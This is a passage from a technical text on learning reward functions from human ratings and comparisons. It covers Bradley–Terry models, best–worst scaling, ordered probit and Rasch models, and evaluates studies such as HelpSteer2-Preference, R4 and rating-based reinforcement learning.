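The two models differ most at high frequencies, where the data are also weakest. If 50 people compare two messages and all call the same one more harmful, the best-fitting distance is infinite. But a true distance of 2.8 logits would produce the same result about one time in twenty, so the data rule out little above that. Another 50 people would hardly help, because unanimous choices look the same whether one message is clearly worse or enormously worse.

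Comparisons with items in between can measure such a gap. Nobody confuses a cup 10 centimetres from the laptop with one at 40, but people sometimes confuse cups whose distances differ by 5%. If they get each of these closer comparisons right three quarters of the time, each step is 1.1 logits, and the roughly 28 steps between 10 and 40 centimetres add up to about 31. This is Fechner's calculation again, with the same assumption and the same logarithmic scale, so comparisons have the same problem of unequal steps as ratings.

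The noise in people's impressions also sets the unit of the fitted scale. If training halves that noise, people's choices become more consistent and every distance on the scale doubles, although the states have not changed. If a developer learns nearness and spillage risk from separate sets of comparisons and adds the two scores, the feature that people judge more consistently will get more weight, whether or not it matters more to them, so she has to set the weights from other evidence.

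### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

The feature traces of Bobu and colleagues collect comparisons without asking for them one at a time. To teach nearness to a laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot records the states along the way, s₀ to s_n, and assumes that each has more of the feature than all those after it. A neural network φ then learns to predict the order, with the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the feature instead of the reward:

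P(s ≻ s′) = e^φ(s)/(e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Ordering alone would let one trace run from 5 to 3 and another from 2 to 0. The learner therefore also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. In the 2021 version by Bobu and colleagues, the full loss is

L = −Σ_ordered log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ_equal [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum covers pairs from the same trace and shrinks as the network gives them values that are further apart in the right order. The second sum covers pairs of starting states and pairs of end states, and is smallest when the network gives both states in a pair the same value.

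A trace of 11 states yields 55 ordered pairs (11 × 10/2). Traces in the robot experiments averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length yields 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces yield 7,410 ordered pairs but only 90 equal pairs, so the researchers repeated each equal pair five times and gave it ten times the weight.

The 55 pairs are not independent, because the ten steps between neighbouring states determine the order of all 11. One mistake can therefore make several pairs wrong. If the person lets the arm drift back at the end, so that the last state is really as near the laptop as the middle of the trace, the last state is wrongly ordered against four or five others. A developer who treated the pairs as independent would greatly overestimate how much she had learned.

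Each pair also shows which state has more of the feature, but not how much more. The label is the same whether the first state is compared with the second or the eleventh. The spacing of the learned values must therefore come from other things, such as the smoothness of the network and the number of states recorded at each distance from the laptop. Someone who moves the arm slowly near the laptop and quickly further away could teach a different curve from someone who moves it steadily.

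The experiments still tested spacing as well as order, because they measured squared error against the true feature. Someone who knew the algorithm taught six features on a real seven-joint arm, and the researchers checked the results on 10,000 states across the arm's reach. According to the 2022 version by Bobu and colleagues, four traces were enough for height above the table and nearness to the laptop, but features with a more complicated shape needed more. For the feature that penalised passing between two objects, the network learned only the general outline from 27 position coordinates, but it recovered the finer structure when given only the nine that mattered. The researchers also had to train on either positions or orientations alone, because the network picked up accidental correlations when it had both.

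In three further tasks, the robot lacked one feature that affected the reward. It learned the feature from up to ten traces, then used a push on the arm to estimate how much weight to give it. The resulting reward was closer to the true one than a reward learned from the same number of whole demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more states (61 on average). This is good evidence for teaching features separately, but not for using traces instead of ratings.

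Twelve people without experience of the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The features they taught had errors much closer to those of the expert's features than to those of an untrained network. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 people a moderate difference could easily go undetected. All twelve had a technical background, had practised on a similar feature and had seen a picture of what the robot learned from it. Several found moving the arm with a mouse frustrating. When the researchers built whole rewards from the novices' features, the advantage over demonstrations became less clear.

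Some features still require ratings. A hand midway between two objects should get a moderate penalty, and a hand directly above one of them the full penalty. By default, a trace that starts midway would teach the robot that both positions are equally bad. The person therefore rates the starting state, for example as 6 out of 10. The learner subtracts 0.6 from that state's value and 1 from the values of other starting states before comparing them, so the loss is smallest when the two starting values differ by 0.4. This uses the difference between two ratings as interval information, which the method otherwise avoids. The default also, in effect, rates every starting state 10 and every end state 0 without asking the person.

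Traces also require a state that a person can change smoothly. Developers have to present texts as separate items, and researchers have compared ratings of such items with several kinds of choice task.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

Comparing every pair in a set of N items takes N(N − 1)/2 judgments, or 4,950 for 100 items. *Best–worst scaling*, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed around 1991, gets more comparisons from each question by showing people four items and asking which has the most of the property and which has the least. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that if A is the most positive and D the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. The two answers therefore order five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

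Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the ratings, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4. For best–worst scaling, the researchers drew 6,414 groups of four terms at random, with each term in eight groups, and ten people picked the most positive and most negative terms in each group. A term's score was the percentage of times people chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative. Both methods used about 64,000 annotations.

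The researchers then split the annotations at random into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The gap was much wider on 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

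When workers rated 180 terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days later, they changed 37% of their own ratings, by 1.27 points on average. Changes were more common after longer intervals. The study did not retest best–worst answers this way.

The 70% saving counts a rating and a best–worst question as one annotation each, although a rating means reading one term and a best–worst question means reading four. To reach 0.95, ratings took ten readings per term, while best–worst scaling took three questions per term, or 12 readings. Best–worst scaling is slower if people spend more than about 3.3 times as long on a group of four as on a single rating. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort involved.

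The split-half test also favours best–worst scaling because both halves of the annotators judged the same groups of terms. A term's score depends on the other terms in its groups as well as on its own meaning, so a mildly positive word will look very positive if its groups are full of insults. The chance grouping of terms therefore pushed a term's two scores in the same direction, which inflated the measured reliability.

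The effect can be large even if annotators never make a mistake. A term that is more positive than a share v of the others will be the most positive of four with probability v³ and the least positive with probability (1 − v)³. If each choice as best counts as 1 and each choice as worst as −1, the results of single groups have a variance of 0.5 across all terms. About 0.27 of this comes from the terms' own positions and 0.23 from their rivals. Averaging over eight groups reduces the rivals' part to 0.029, so scores from two separate draws of groups would correlate at

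0.27/(0.27 + 0.029) ≈ 0.90,

although the two halves of the annotators would agree perfectly. Real annotators make mistakes, which weakens the influence of the rivals, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it fits another of the results. Reliability was about the same with one, one and a half or two groups per term, as long as the total number of annotations was equal. Fewer groups should leave more to luck, and a test that misses this luck would show no difference.

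The same effect may explain much of the gap for negated phrases. Phrases such as "nothing wrong" are probably all about equally positive, so there are few real differences for ratings to measure. Best–worst scores would still differ consistently if the phrases were compared with different terms. The two methods' scores had a correlation of −0.05 for these 83 phrases and 0.93 across all terms. Drawing new groups for each half would show how much of the advantage is real. A fitted model such as Bradley–Terry, which accounts for the strength of the terms in each comparison, should reduce the problem, though Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite research in which simple counting gave similar results.

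### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

For chatbot responses, the best matched data come from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released preferences that annotators had given alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. After scoring two responses to the same prompt, an annotator immediately chose between them on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

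Annotators agreed about as well on the raw preferences (a weighted kappa of 0.489) as on the raw helpfulness ratings (0.465). The published preferences have a kappa of 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the published ratings, but much of that comes from filtering. The researchers cleaned up the preferences much as they had the ratings, but also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which left the pairs on which people agree most easily. The raw figures don't show that comparing two responses is much more consistent than rating them.

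The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. Some of this is probably due to the procedure, since a person who has just scored two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. When the two ratings were equal, the annotators still had an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences capture finer distinctions than a five-point scale.

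That is plausible, but annotators had to choose a side, so some of the 45.5% agreement could be due to chance. Three annotators choosing at random between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other would all agree a quarter of the time, and the filtering raises that share when a pair has four or five annotators.

Pairwise judgments may have order effects too. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Ratings favoured the second response by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or people may favour what they read last. Randomly swapping the order would separate the two explanations.

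The researchers also trained reward models on both kinds of label and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, with each pair's loss multiplied by the strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then Bradley–Terry with strength | 93.7 |

The test has 2,985 items, so chance could easily produce the gap between 93.0 and 92.7. Ratings and preferences did about equally well once the learner used the strength of the preference. How it used the strength also mattered, since a version that required the two scores to differ by at least one, two or three points, depending on the strength, did no better than using direction alone. Combining ratings and preferences gave the best result, and further adjusting the model's weights raised it to 94.1.

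RewardBench tests only the order of two responses, so it doesn't measure how each format affects the spacing between scores. Regression produced scores mostly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard all responses below some standard can therefore use the regression scores but not the Bradley–Terry scores.

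The two formats can also contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model score robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. In 20% of pairs, the video that won the comparison had the lower score. Comparisons matched human experts' rankings better than scores did. An AI model supplied both kinds of label, so the result only suggests what might happen with human raters.

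### Saying how much better

A slider between two options combines a comparison with a rating. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot movements, P and Q, and let them place a slider anywhere from "strongly prefer Q" (−1) to "strongly prefer P" (1). Their model of the answer is

ψ = (r(P) − r(Q))/β,

cut off at −1 and 1, with normally distributed noise added. The learner estimates β, the difference in reward at which a person moves the slider all the way to one end, because people differ in how readily they do so.

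Suppose P is better than Q by two units of nearness and worse by one unit of tilt, with weights w₁ and w₂ on the two features. If a person simply chooses P, the learner can infer that 2w₁ is greater than w₂. If the person instead sets a slider to 0.5, and does so without error, the learner can infer that 2w₁ − w₂ equals half of β, which rules out far more combinations of weights.

In a driving simulation with ten features, the slider made the learned weights more accurate. After 20 questions, their similarity to the true weights (where 1 is perfect) was 0.86 with the slider, compared with 0.77 when simulated users could only choose a side or answer "about equal". But the simulated users' slider answers had little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After pilot trials, the researchers settled on 0.35 for real people, and they suspect that such a high value means the model of the answers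 is partly wrong.

They then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served a drink. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later answers significantly better than ten choices did. But the later answers in the main test were also slider positions, so people who had used the slider had an advantage. Participants were about equally satisfied with the movements the robot learned from either format. They found choices slightly easier and the slider no more expressive. Satisfaction may have been similar partly because plain choices left little room for improvement. In the simulation, they led to movements worth 97% of the best possible reward when the questions were well chosen.

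### Can comparisons identify the best model?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that collecting only comparisons is a mistake. They prove that no method that learns from choices between responses to the same prompt can always find the model a developer would prefer.

The proof uses two models and two prompts, with model A giving the better response to the first prompt and model B to the second. A developer who cares more about the first prompt should choose A, and one who cares more about the second should choose B. Both developers prefer the same response on each prompt, so their pairwise judgments form identical datasets. Any fixed method must therefore return the same model for both developers, which will be wrong for one of them. In the researchers' example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and the other improves the style of two harmless answers.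 Counting wins favours the model with the better style by two to one. The two routes past the laptop had the same problem, since the order of the states didn't determine which total was smaller.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out only comparisons *within* a prompt, so it does not fully support the argument built on it. A developer could also ask people which matters more, the medical correction or the two improvements in style, and enough comparisons of this kind would reveal the missing weights. For a feature such as harmfulness, people can directly compare responses to different prompts.

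The theorem also assumes that choices are noiseless. With noisy choices, Bradley–Terry can recover distances from choice frequencies if its assumptions hold. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people would almost always choose the response without the spelling mistake and almost always choose the one without the dangerous advice, so the two improvements would look equally important. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so a learner can't observe how often each response would be chosen. The first reply is strong, and more data would not solve the problem it identifies. The second is weaker because a reward model can pool similar pairs.

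Their alternative is to ask how much money an improvement is worth. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one with the other. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing between the two. Training then fits the difference between the two responses' rewards to the stated amount by least squares. On pairs held out of training, a model trained this way had a squared error 56% lower than one trained on choices.

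That figure is weak evidence about which format is better, because the researchers measured the error against stated amounts, which only one of the models had learned to predict. The other had learned rewards in units that come from the noise in choices. Unless these units are first converted into money, part of the error comes only from the difference in units. The result does show that the stated amounts contain a pattern that a model can learn, so they are not pure noise.

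Another experiment provides a fairer test because its standard is an overall preference between models, not an amount of money. Labellers judged responses to three prompts in both formats, then said which of two complete models they preferred. The method based on amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and the method based on choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and in those the method based on amounts was right far more often. But the same people supplied the amounts and the overall preference, and someone who has just put a high price on one correction may feel bound to prefer the model that makes it.

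The results of ordinary training were mixed. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the response that people preferred 51.6% of the time, and the model trained on choices did so 51.1% of the time, both close to chance. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the scores were 56.7% and 52.8%, but this again uses the stated amounts as the standard. On differences of style, the model trained on choices did better, scoring 66.7% against 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of comparisons and the model trained on choices won 3.8%.

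Money has a true zero and a familiar unit, but a stated amount is still a graded judgment with its own response function. If a labeller divides a fixed budget among several improvements, as in Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, her offer for one depends on how serious the others are. Matthews and Stewart found that guesses about the price of shoes moved towards the previous guess, and offers may well do the same. Nobody in Whitfill and Slocum's study paid, and they cite a meta-analysis of *hypothetical bias*, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. They suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which would remove a bias that inflates every offer by the same factor but has the same drawback as normalising ratings.

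The method depends most on the assumption that an improvement worth $5 is worth exactly five improvements of $1. A developer can test this with three responses to the same prompt, as with judgments of differences in harm. If a labeller's offers for the improvements from worst to middle and from middle to best don't add up to her offer for the improvement from worst to best, her offers aren't proportional to the size of the improvement, and adding them up can favour the wrong model.

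## How a learner can model graded labels

A learner can model how a rater arrives at her answer, instead of treating her rating as the amount of the feature plus noise. It then looks for the feature function φ that makes the observed labels most probable. The model can include the points at which she moves from one answer to the next, her habits, and the items she has just seen. Each addition removes one kind of error but needs extra data or an extra assumption.

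### From regression to thresholds

Squared-error regression handles only errors that average out to zero at every state. An *ordered probit* model also handles unequal steps on the scale. It assumes that the rater has an impression φ(s) + ε, where ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … divide the possible impressions into categories. She answers 0 below the first threshold, 1 between the first and second, and so on, so that

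P(y = k) = F((τ_{k+1} − φ(s))/σ) − F((τ_k − φ(s))/σ),

where F(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The lowest category has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one. An *ordered logit* model uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

Suppose a state has φ = 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the scale has three categories scored 0 to 2. The table shows ratings from two people who differ only in their thresholds.

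| Thresholds | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 7% | 62% | 31% | 1.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 31% | 62% | 7% | 0.76 |

A regression on labels rescaled to 0–1 would estimate φ at 0.62 from the first person's ratings and 0.38 from the second's. More ratings from the second person would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. An ordered model given the thresholds would recover 0.6 from either person's ratings.

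The model also handles ratings at the ends of the scale. A top rating means only that the impression was above the last threshold, so it doesn't pull the estimate for an extreme state back towards the scale's maximum.

But the learner has to estimate the thresholds too, and ratings alone do not determine their zero or unit. Adding 5 to φ and to both thresholds leaves every probability unchanged, and so does doubling φ, the thresholds and the noise. In a tutorial for psychologists, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) fix the unit by setting the noise to 1 and the zero by leaving the constant term out of the regression. A learner could equally well fix the two thresholds, for example at 0 and 1.

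The spacing of φ then depends on an assumption about noise. If errors in a rater's impressions grow in proportion to the amount of the feature, as Weber's law suggests, the logarithm of the impression has constant noise. An ordered probit will then fit the ratings very well with log φ in place of φ. The fitted values will rank the states correctly but get the distances between them wrong. The ordered model assumes equal noise along the feature instead of equal steps on the scale, and this assumption is more plausible for some features than for others.

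Bürkner and Vuorre describe two other families of ordered model. *Adjacent-category* models compare each category with the next one up. *Sequential* models suit scales where each level can be reached only by passing through all the lower ones. Their example is the length of a marriage, since a couple can divorce in the seventh year only if they stayed married for six. A robot's progress through a task has the same structure when the stages have a fixed order.

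### When average ratings reverse the order

The two people in the example above had different thresholds, but averages can mislead even when everyone has the same thresholds. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating category numbers as quantities can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse its direction. Liddell and Kruschke also surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for scales that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the category numbers as quantities.

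All three errors can occur when impressions vary more for some states than for others. In the following example, every rater has thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7.

| State | True amount | Noise | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1.69 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.6 | 1.36 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.6 | 1.47 |
| D | 1.14 | 0.6 | 1.69 |

A and B have the same amount of the feature but different average ratings. A and D have the same average, although D has far more of the feature. C has more of the feature than A but a lower average. The averages fall because the scale's maximum of 2 cuts off unusually high impressions but not unusually low ones.

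These are the averages that an unlimited number of ratings would give, so averaging several ordinal measurements does not solve the problem, as Liddell and Kruschke find. If the feature is harmfulness and people disagree widely about reply C, a policy trained to keep average harm ratings low would choose C over A, even though A is less harmful.

An ordered model that assumes the same noise for every state would make this mistake too. To avoid it, the model has to estimate the noise separately for each state or kind of state, which requires at least three categories. With only two, each state yields a single frequency, which can't determine both an amount and a noise level. Liddell and Kruschke also warn that there is no sure way to detect the error from an analysis that treats the numbers as quantities, so a developer has to fit the ordered model to find out whether she needs it.

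Sometimes no single number describes a state's ratings well. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) imagine 100 marines and 100 students who report how often they feel sad.

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

The students have the higher average sadness rating, but more of the marines are always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend checking whether one distribution lies above the other at every threshold before comparing averages. If these were harm ratings of two chatbot replies, a developer who wanted fewer "always" ratings would choose a different reply from one who wanted a lower average.

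An ordered probit can match the share of marines at or below each category to within four percentage points if their noise is set to about three times the students'. The marines could all be unsure, or they could be two camps with firm and opposite answers. One rating per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases with this model, so a good fit doesn't show that the marines are all unsure.

### Thresholds and noise for each rater

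The next step gives each rater thresholds of her own. The *graded response model*, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 for test questions, has the form

P(y ≥ k) = 1/(1 + e^−a_j(φ(s) − τ_jk)).

Here, φ belongs to the state and j is the rater, whereas in a test φ would be a student's ability and j a question. The slope a_j is large for a consistent rater and small for a noisy one, so the learner gives the noisy rater's labels less weight. Because every threshold is a free parameter, the model can represent a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale or one who prefers its ends.

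The *many-facet Rasch model* is simpler. It gives each rater a single severity, α_j, which shifts all her thresholds together:

log(P(y = k)/P(y = k − 1)) = φ(s) − α_j − τ_k.

The two people in the first example differ in exactly this way, since both of the second person's thresholds are 0.2 higher. For 100 raters and a five-point scale, this model has 100 severities and four shared thresholds, while the graded response model has 400 thresholds and 100 slopes. With 20 or 30 labels per person, a developer can hardly estimate the larger model unless she assumes raters resemble one another and pulls each person's estimates towards the group's.

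Severity is identifiable only if something connects the raters, because raising all of one person's thresholds by 0.2 has the same effect on her ratings as lowering all her states by 0.2. Schnuerch and colleagues note that, more generally, a model with separate free thresholds for each group fits any set of ratings perfectly, so it cannot show how the groups differ.

The usual solution is to have raters rate some of the same states. If both people rate the state with intensity 0.6, the gap between their ratings of 1.24 and 0.76 must come from the raters. The overlap can also be indirect, with Ana sharing states with Ben and Ben with Carl, but errors build up along the chain. One well-measured shared state is enough to estimate a difference in severity, but estimating a difference in stretch takes at least two. The developer also has to fix the average severity, for example at zero.

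Randomly assigning states to raters can replace having them rate the same states, if each rater sees enough states. Modeling φ with a neural network also links raters, but more weakly. If the network treats two similar states as nearly equal, we can compare the people who rated them, but the comparison is only as good as the network's measure of similarity.

All these models assume that everyone judges the same φ. No choice of thresholds would reconcile the ratings of the psychiatrist who rated explicit disclaimers with those of the one who rated referrals to a professional. The model would treat their disagreement as noise and probably assign one of them a low reliability.

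### The previous item and the batch

Carry-over and context can enter the impression as extra terms. For a state shown at position t in batch b, the impression becomes

φ(s_t) + β y_{t−1} + γ φ(s_{t−1}) + δ_b + ε.

Here β measures the effect of the previous answer, γ the effect of the previous state, and δ_b the shift in the batch. The learner uses these terms to explain the labels, but drops them and keeps φ when it computes rewards.

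The learner can separate the order terms from φ only if the order varies between raters. The batch term is ambiguous in the same way as a rater's severity, because harm ratings can be lower either because the batch contains better behaviour or because the standard is more lenient.

A constant shift is also too simple if raters spread each batch over the whole scale, as range–frequency theory predicts. In the earlier example of a robot that learned to keep its distance, a nearness of 2 got a rating of 0 in the early batch and 4.5 in the late one, and a nearness of 5 got 3.1 and 10. Those two shared states are enough to estimate a shift and a stretch:

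early rating = 0.56 × (late rating − 4.5).

The late rating of 6.75 for a nearness of 3 converts to 1.3, well below the early rating of 5 for a nearness of 6, so the pooled labels are in the right order again. The conversion is approximate because rank effects distort the scale nonlinearly as well as stretching it.

| Model | Error it handles | What must be fixed or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error regression | Random noise | The scale's steps must be equal |
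| Ordered probit or logit | Unequal steps and the ends of the scale | A zero and a unit for φ |
| Many-facet Rasch | Strict and lenient raters | States that raters share, and the average severity |
| Graded response | Stretched scales and noisy raters | Several shared states, or similar raters |
| Terms for order and batch | Carry-over and shifting standards | Varied orders, and states that batches share |

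A rating of a whole trajectory can also depend on the order of events within it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley et al., 2022) models this with a hidden state h that the learner updates at each step. The predicted label is the sum of rewards R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where a_t is the robot's action. A neural network learns both R and the rule for updating h by minimizing the squared error of the predicted labels. In one of the paper's tasks, a treasure has value only if the robot has already fetched a key, and the robot's position alone doesn't show whether it has.

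Early and colleagues suggest that h could represent either a missing fact about the world, such as the key, or a change in the rater, such as her mood or a bias in how she adds up moments. A learner needs to treat these two cases in opposite ways. Early and colleagues include h in the reward and let the robot observe it, which is right for the key. But if h encodes a rater's tendency to overvalue a pleasant ending, the robot will learn to produce pleasant endings. A learner can't tell from the labels which case it faces. The experiments also used labels generated by programmed rules, so they don't test the method on human bias.

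### Classes with boundaries

Reward-learning researchers have developed losses of their own for graded labels. In White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a person watches one short clip at a time and assigns it to one of a few ordered classes. The learner adds up its predicted rewards over the clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest 1. If R is the rescaled total and class i runs from boundary B_i to B_{i+1}, the model gives the class a probability proportional to

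e^{−k(R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1})},

where a larger k means less noise. Between its own boundaries the exponent is positive, and for all other classes it is zero or negative, so the class containing R is the most probable.

The learner sets the boundaries by counting how many clips a person gave each label. If the person calls three of ten clips bad, five neutral and two good, the first boundary lies halfway between the third and fourth lowest predicted totals, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. A strict rater therefore gets different boundaries from a lenient one without any extra parameters. This works for one person at a time, since pooling the counts would blend different raters' standards.

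White and colleagues describe each class as most probable at its midpoint, so that training pulls the totals there. That is roughly right for classes in the middle of the scale but wrong for the top and bottom ones. Dividing the probabilities of two neighbouring classes gives

log(Q(i+1)/Q(i)) = k(B_{i+2} − B_i)(R − B_{i+1}),

which makes this an adjacent-category model, like the many-facet Rasch model without raters. The odds of the top class keep rising with R, so training pushes the best clips to 1 and the worst to 0. Between them, it gives a clip that is barely neutral and one that is almost good the same target. White and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not try to distinguish clips within a class.

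In their user study, 20 people with no experience of the tasks each taught a simulated robot twice, once by rating single clips and once by choosing between two clips, for 30 minutes each time. The order of the two methods was random. Seven people taught a two-legged "cheetah" to run, seven taught a swimmer to move forward, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip.

Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 choices. They found ratings less demanding and less frustrating, though they liked the two methods equally. Ratings led to better swimming than choices did, and to similar results for the cheetah. White and colleagues also report that ratings did clearly better on the cheetah among the best three participants, but this is weak evidence because they chose those three afterwards. For the backflip, they judged videos of the best policy from each method and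 preferred the one from ratings.

The ratings in this study had only two classes, so each carried at most one bit, the same as a choice between two clips. The study therefore compares judging one clip with judging two, and doesn't show that finer grades help. One of the researchers tested finer grades by teaching the cheetah three times with each number of classes from two to eight. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. In simulations with programmed raters, more classes helped one robot and hurt another.

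### Learning from ranks alone

Kharyal and colleagues avoid boundaries altogether. At each training step, their method, R4, does the following.

1. It draws one trajectory from each class.
2. It adds up the predicted rewards of each trajectory.
3. It ranks the totals, from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest of n classes.
4. It compares each rank with the trajectory's class and takes the mean squared difference as the loss.

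Suppose that three trajectories belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model's totals give them ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²)/3 = 0.67,

and it falls to zero when the first and third trajectories change places. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives the training algorithm no direction to move in. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly. With strong smoothing, totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 might get soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 in place of 1, 0 and 2.

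Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the smallest loss are exactly those that rank every trajectory above all trajectories from lower classes. This set therefore includes the person's true reward function and excludes any that contradict her labels. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true reward function, the soft ranks are accurate enough, and the labels contain no noise.

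The guarantee covers only the order of the trajectories, not how far apart they are. It is still more useful than an ordering of single states, because R4 ranks whole trajectories, which directly constrains their totals. The distances would matter if the robot had to weigh a risky plan against a safe one.

The assumption of noise-free labels is the weakest part, since one careless label can make the required order impossible. In an appendix, Kharyal and colleagues argue that with noisy labels, the loss pushes each trajectory's rank towards its average rating. R4 would still learn the right order if better trajectories get higher average ratings. Liddell and Kruschke's reversals show how that condition can fail even when no rater is careless or hostile. Kharyal and colleagues also note that their argument doesn't account for R4 sampling trajectories by their noisy labels.

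They also tested noise in a simulation by moving some labels up or down one class at random. R4 with 80% of the labels moved did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10% moved. This noise was fairly mild because moves up and down were equally likely and mostly cancelled out.

Their user study involved eight people, six of them with a background in machine learning or AI. Seven rated clips of Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, the one-legged robot, which has to hop forward. Each person chose how many classes to use, and the choices ranged from 4 to 12. The researchers used 100 ratings per person and task to train reward models with both methods, then trained robots on those models.

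| Task | Return with R4 | Return with White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant, and R4 did almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. This is good evidence that R4 uses uneven, personal scales better than the older method. The evidence about how it handles disagreement between people is weaker, because the researchers trained a separate model for each person, so different standards never mixed. The instructions had also told participants beforehand which behaviours were better. The study didn't compare ratings with choices. In simulations that made this comparison, R4 ended with significantly higher returns than all four rival methods on four of six tasks.

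R4 also allows the classes to change during training. At first, when nearly all behaviour is poor, raters can use several classes to separate degrees of failure. Later the learner merges these into one "low" class, and raters can add new classes at the top. This is one way to handle shifting standards, because each change to the scale is explicit. But in the experiments that used changing classes, a program assigned the classes from fixed ranges of the true return. If a person's idea of a "4" drifted without her noticing, she would put different levels of quality in the same class, and R4 could not detect it.

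### Graded comparisons and doubtful labels

A grade can also describe a comparison, as when one response is "slightly better" than another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn such answers into numbers Z between 0 and 1 and adapt the Bradley–Terry loss to

−Z log p − (1 − Z) log(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability that the first response is better. If "better" is 1 and "slightly better" is 0.75, the loss for a slightly better response is smallest when p is 0.75, which puts the two rewards 1.1 logits apart. A plain "better" has no such stopping point and keeps pushing them further apart.

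The method assumes that the average of Z over annotators equals the share of people who prefer the first response. Under that assumption, finer labels are less noisy. If the share is 0.8, a label that can only be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. With a middle option of 0.5, annotators could answer 0.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in 60%, which gives the same average but a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that this reduces a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise.

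In their experiments, the smaller of two reward models scored 76.7% on RewardBench after training on two-level labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The larger model gained about as much. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were under one percentage point. A strong existing reward model generated all the labels in a way that made the assumption true. The results therefore show how much finer labels could help, but not whether people provide such labels.

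People may well not use the labels this way. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators would then have to guess how many people prefer the response, which is different from judging how much better it is, as the earlier example of the spelling mistake showed.

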